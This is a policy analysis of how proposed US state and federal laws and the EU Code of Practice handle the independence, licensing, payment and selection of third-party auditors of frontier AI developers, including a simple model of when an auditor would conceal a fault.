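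The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. Suppose a developer's framework calls for yearly tests of a model's hacking skills, and the developer releases a new model every three months. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had run the yearly test, although three of the four models had gone out untested. Even a completely honest auditor wouldn't help much here, because its contract is to check compliance, not whether the framework requires enough testing.

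The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid it to copy documents or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It may remove trade secrets and details that could threaten its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each removal. This right to redact is narrower than the one Anthropic had over METR's November reports, which covered any non-public information. But the developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and state officials who ask for the report also get the redacted version.

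### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the federal bill. The House referred it to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. It would create two kinds of audit. The first closely follows Illinois, including its ban on a financial interest in either direction, but the auditor could also speak to staff and examine systems.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, to hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. IVOs would have to show their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and report where their money comes from, and the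 government would have to revoke the licence if "a material change" compromised that independence. They could subcontract work to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

At least every six months, an IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't read the final report first and persuade the IVO to soften a finding before the government sees it. The developer can still ask for changes to a draft, unless the regulations forbid it. The developer publishes a redacted version, and the government can review any redaction it thinks goes too far.

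The table leaves out provisions that concern neither ownership nor the contract, such as the protection of whistleblowers.

| Text | Ownership and control | Fees | Who chooses | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No "operational or management dependence" on the auditee | Market rate, never based on results | The developer, if it wants an IVO | Not specified |
| AB 1405, California | No interest likely to impair independence | "Reasonable compensation" | The auditee | The auditee |
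| SB 315, Illinois | No financial interest in either direction | Allowed, but never based on results | The developer | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois | The developer | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends the government a full one |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Independent of the AI industry | Left to regulations | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The government and the developer at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted copy |

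### Codes, standards and a promise

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except when a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. Like the American texts, this part of the code lets developers appoint their own evaluators.

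The code would also help evaluators that nobody has hired. After releasing a model, signatories are to give some independent evaluators free access to it, and not to retaliate against those who publish their findings responsibly. In the reporting condition, this lowers R, the business or access that a truthful evaluator could lose, without anyone paying the evaluator. It doesn't help evaluators that want access before release, when a warning could do the most good.

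Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, most of which are contract terms. The researchers' open letter in September covered both ownership and contracts. It was stricter than Illinois in objecting to auditors doing significant business with any frontier developer, not just the one under audit.

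The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to have an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A company that hired a friendly auditor would not break any law.

### How today's evaluators would fare

None of the mandatory rules applies yet, and the California rules will cover only audits of compliance with state law. But we can check which of today's evaluators they would disqualify.

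Under the Illinois Act, Anthropic's $1 million stake in Goodfire would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, no matter how little influence the stake gives. Goodfire could still audit OpenAI, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide whether a company partly owned by a developer is independent of the industry, and they could reasonably decide that it is not.

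Accenture is harder to classify because it apparently owns no part of Anthropic but has a joint business with it. An Illinois court might decide that this isn't a financial interest in the other company. AB 1405 mentions business relationships, so Accenture would have to argue that this one was unlikely to impair its independence.

Apollo could charge OpenAI for an audit under any of the texts. If OpenAI had installed Apollo's monitoring tools, AB 1405 might stop Apollo from assessing them. But the ban covers work done "for the auditee", and Apollo could argue that it built the tools for the general market.

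METR would meet the rules most easily, since it takes no fee and has no owners. The free tokens it gets from developers wouldn't count against it, because the rules on pay only cover payment for good results.

### Would licences prevent rubber-stamping?

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored SB 813, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. It also supports the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that perfect rules can't keep up with the technology, and that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would do better. The government would set the goal and license the independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to find better methods. A supporter at the Foundation for American Innovation also hopes to use specialists' expertise and competitive incentives.

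Licensing can deter leniency because an independent verification organisation (IVO) that loses its licence loses all its clients, whereas reporting a fault might lose it only one. But the developer still decides which licensed IVO gets the contract. New York licensed its vehicle inspection stations, and they still became more lenient when they had more competitors nearby. IVOs may also compete by being lenient, unless their customers want to find faults, in which case they may compete to be thorough.

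The reporting condition gives a rough idea of when the threat to the licence is strong enough. Take the earlier company, whose owners feel the whole loss of any business (d = 1) and value their mission at 10. Suppose each developer it audits is worth 100 in future business, and it would lose its licence if someone caught it concealing a fault. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the result depends on how many clients it has:

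| Clients | Expected gain from reporting the fault | Loss from offending one client | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 60 | 100 | Conceals |
| 9 | 10 + 0.1 × 900 = 100 | 100 | Just reports |
| 40 | 10 + 0.1 × 4,000 = 410 | 100 | Reports |

Fathom's argument therefore works well for an IVO with dozens of clients. But few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, and several IVOs would share them. For the argument to hold, an IVO with five clients would need to face at least an 18% chance of getting caught, or 36% if the government revoked the licence in only half of the cases it caught.

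Revoking a licence might also be difficult. If there were only three IVOs, closing one could leave some developers without an auditor, because the other two might not have enough staff to take over its clients. Officials who foresaw this might only issue a warning. The threat of punishment would be more believable if the government could temporarily bar an IVO from taking new clients while it finished its current work.

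The FRONTIER Act tries to hold IVOs responsible for outcomes. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified turn out not to control catastrophic risks adequately. The IVO can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem in its report and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to apply. This exception is fair to an honest IVO, but it also rewards IVOs for listing every weakness they can think of. If a report contains 200 recommendations, the developer will probably miss some of them, and after an accident the IVO may be able to point to the relevant one. Readers who want to know whether the model is safe will learn much less from such a report than from one that names the two worst problems.

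The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Small evaluators may need this protection, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But it would leave loss of the licence as almost the only possible penalty for a careless report.

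How well the licence works would therefore depend on whether the government checks the IVOs' reports. The bill allows the Department of Commerce to back-check an IVO's findings by ordering a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" them. It doesn't say how often the department should do this or who should do the assessment, so the department could ask the same IVO. Requiring a minimum share of back-checks, like the 20% in Gujarat, would make it harder for a future administration to stop checking.

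### Who else could choose and pay?

Raji and colleagues want a regulator to choose or pay the auditors. There is better evidence for having the regulator choose them, because of the Italian reform. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this with a small change. The Department of Commerce would already have a list of licensed IVOs, so it could assign them instead of letting developers pick.

But this would give officials a power they could misuse too. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the under secretary who licenses IVOs. The same department runs the testing centre whose reports officials reportedly paused in June. An administration could send a lenient auditor to a company it liked and a hostile one to a company it disliked. Choosing auditors by lottery would prevent both, as long as enough IVOs were qualified for each kind of work. If there were only a few, the department could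 draw two names at random and let the developer reject one if it gave a public reason.

Koivula and Tlaie propose pooled funding for AI evaluation. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its Act, including filing statements about who owns them. The FRONTIER Act would charge similar fees. Lawmakers could pay auditors the same way, with each developer contributing according to its revenue. Developers charged for their own audits would have a reason to keep them short. In a pool of five developers with equal revenue, each would pay only a fifth of any extra cost of its own audit.

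A pool works only if it also chooses the auditor, as the one in Gujarat did. If it only refunded each developer for the IVO it hired, the IVO would still depend on that developer for its next contract. Developers also shouldn't control a pool that they pay into, because five companies that disliked the same strict evaluator could drop it together, which would hurt it far more than losing one client.

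Brundage and colleagues accept both non-profit and for-profit auditors and rely on rules against conflicts of interest, as do most of the new texts. This approach keeps the market open, which matters in a field with so few specialists. AB 1405 sensibly lets a developer's former employees audit it within twelve months of leaving, unless they had a large part in the work under audit. But conflict-of-interest rules are much better at catching interests an auditor already has, such as a shareholding, than interests it hopes to have, such as next year's contract.

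Stein and colleagues would have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests. None of the American texts does this, although the government would license IVOs under the federal bill. The criteria in Stein and colleagues' study of nine industries fit some audits better than others. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon involves serious harm to outsiders, uncertain risks and secret information, so there is a strong case for a public body with security clearance to do it. None of these criteria applies to checking whether a developer published its framework on time.

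If a public body did all the audits, the results might not be published, a drawback that Stein and colleagues' criteria don't cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to publish the IVO's redacted report within 30 days, even if the government objects. The American testing centre has no duty to publish its reports. If a public body took over the weapons tests, the law could require it to publish a short statement of its conclusions by a fixed date, without the dangerous details.

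### When an auditor changes hands

A rule that checks ownership only at licensing can't protect against a later sale. The FRONTIER Act handles this best, because an IVO would lose its licence if a change compromised its independence. The government would still need to learn of the sale quickly, and the bill leaves the timing of funding reports to regulations.

SB 813 requires IVOs to report changes in governance or funding once a year. If a developer bought an IVO just after a yearly report, the state might not learn about it for almost a year. AB 1405 gives auditors 90 days to correct their registration, but the form doesn't ask for ownership, so a sale alone might not require a correction. The rule against impaired independence would still apply, but enforcing it would depend on someone noticing the problem and complaining.

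The Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor in which it has an interest, but it doesn't forbid the developer to buy the auditor a week after the report comes out. If the two had discussed a price during the audit, the auditor's owners would have had a strong reason to be lenient. AB 1405 specifically prevents a tester from discussing a job with the auditee during an audit. It has no specific rule against the tester's employer discussing its own sale to the auditee. The general rule on conflicts might cover those talks, but a ban on buying an auditor within, say, three years of its last report would be much easier to enforce.

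The Illinois rule also leaves out investors with a stake in both the developer and the auditor, because it covers only stakes that the two have in each other. Moody's gave better ratings to companies that its large shareholders had invested in, which this rule would have allowed. Illinois does require private developers to name anyone who owns 5% or more of them, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic, though valuable, would be too small to be listed. Auditors and their donors don't have to disclose anything under this requirement.

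None of the American texts protects an evaluator like METR when it works without an appointment under the law. In Illinois, only the auditor that the developer hires has a legal right of access. That auditor no longer has to bargain for documents, but it may lose its access the following year if the developer hires someone else. An unpaid evaluator with no appointment must still negotiate access with the developer.
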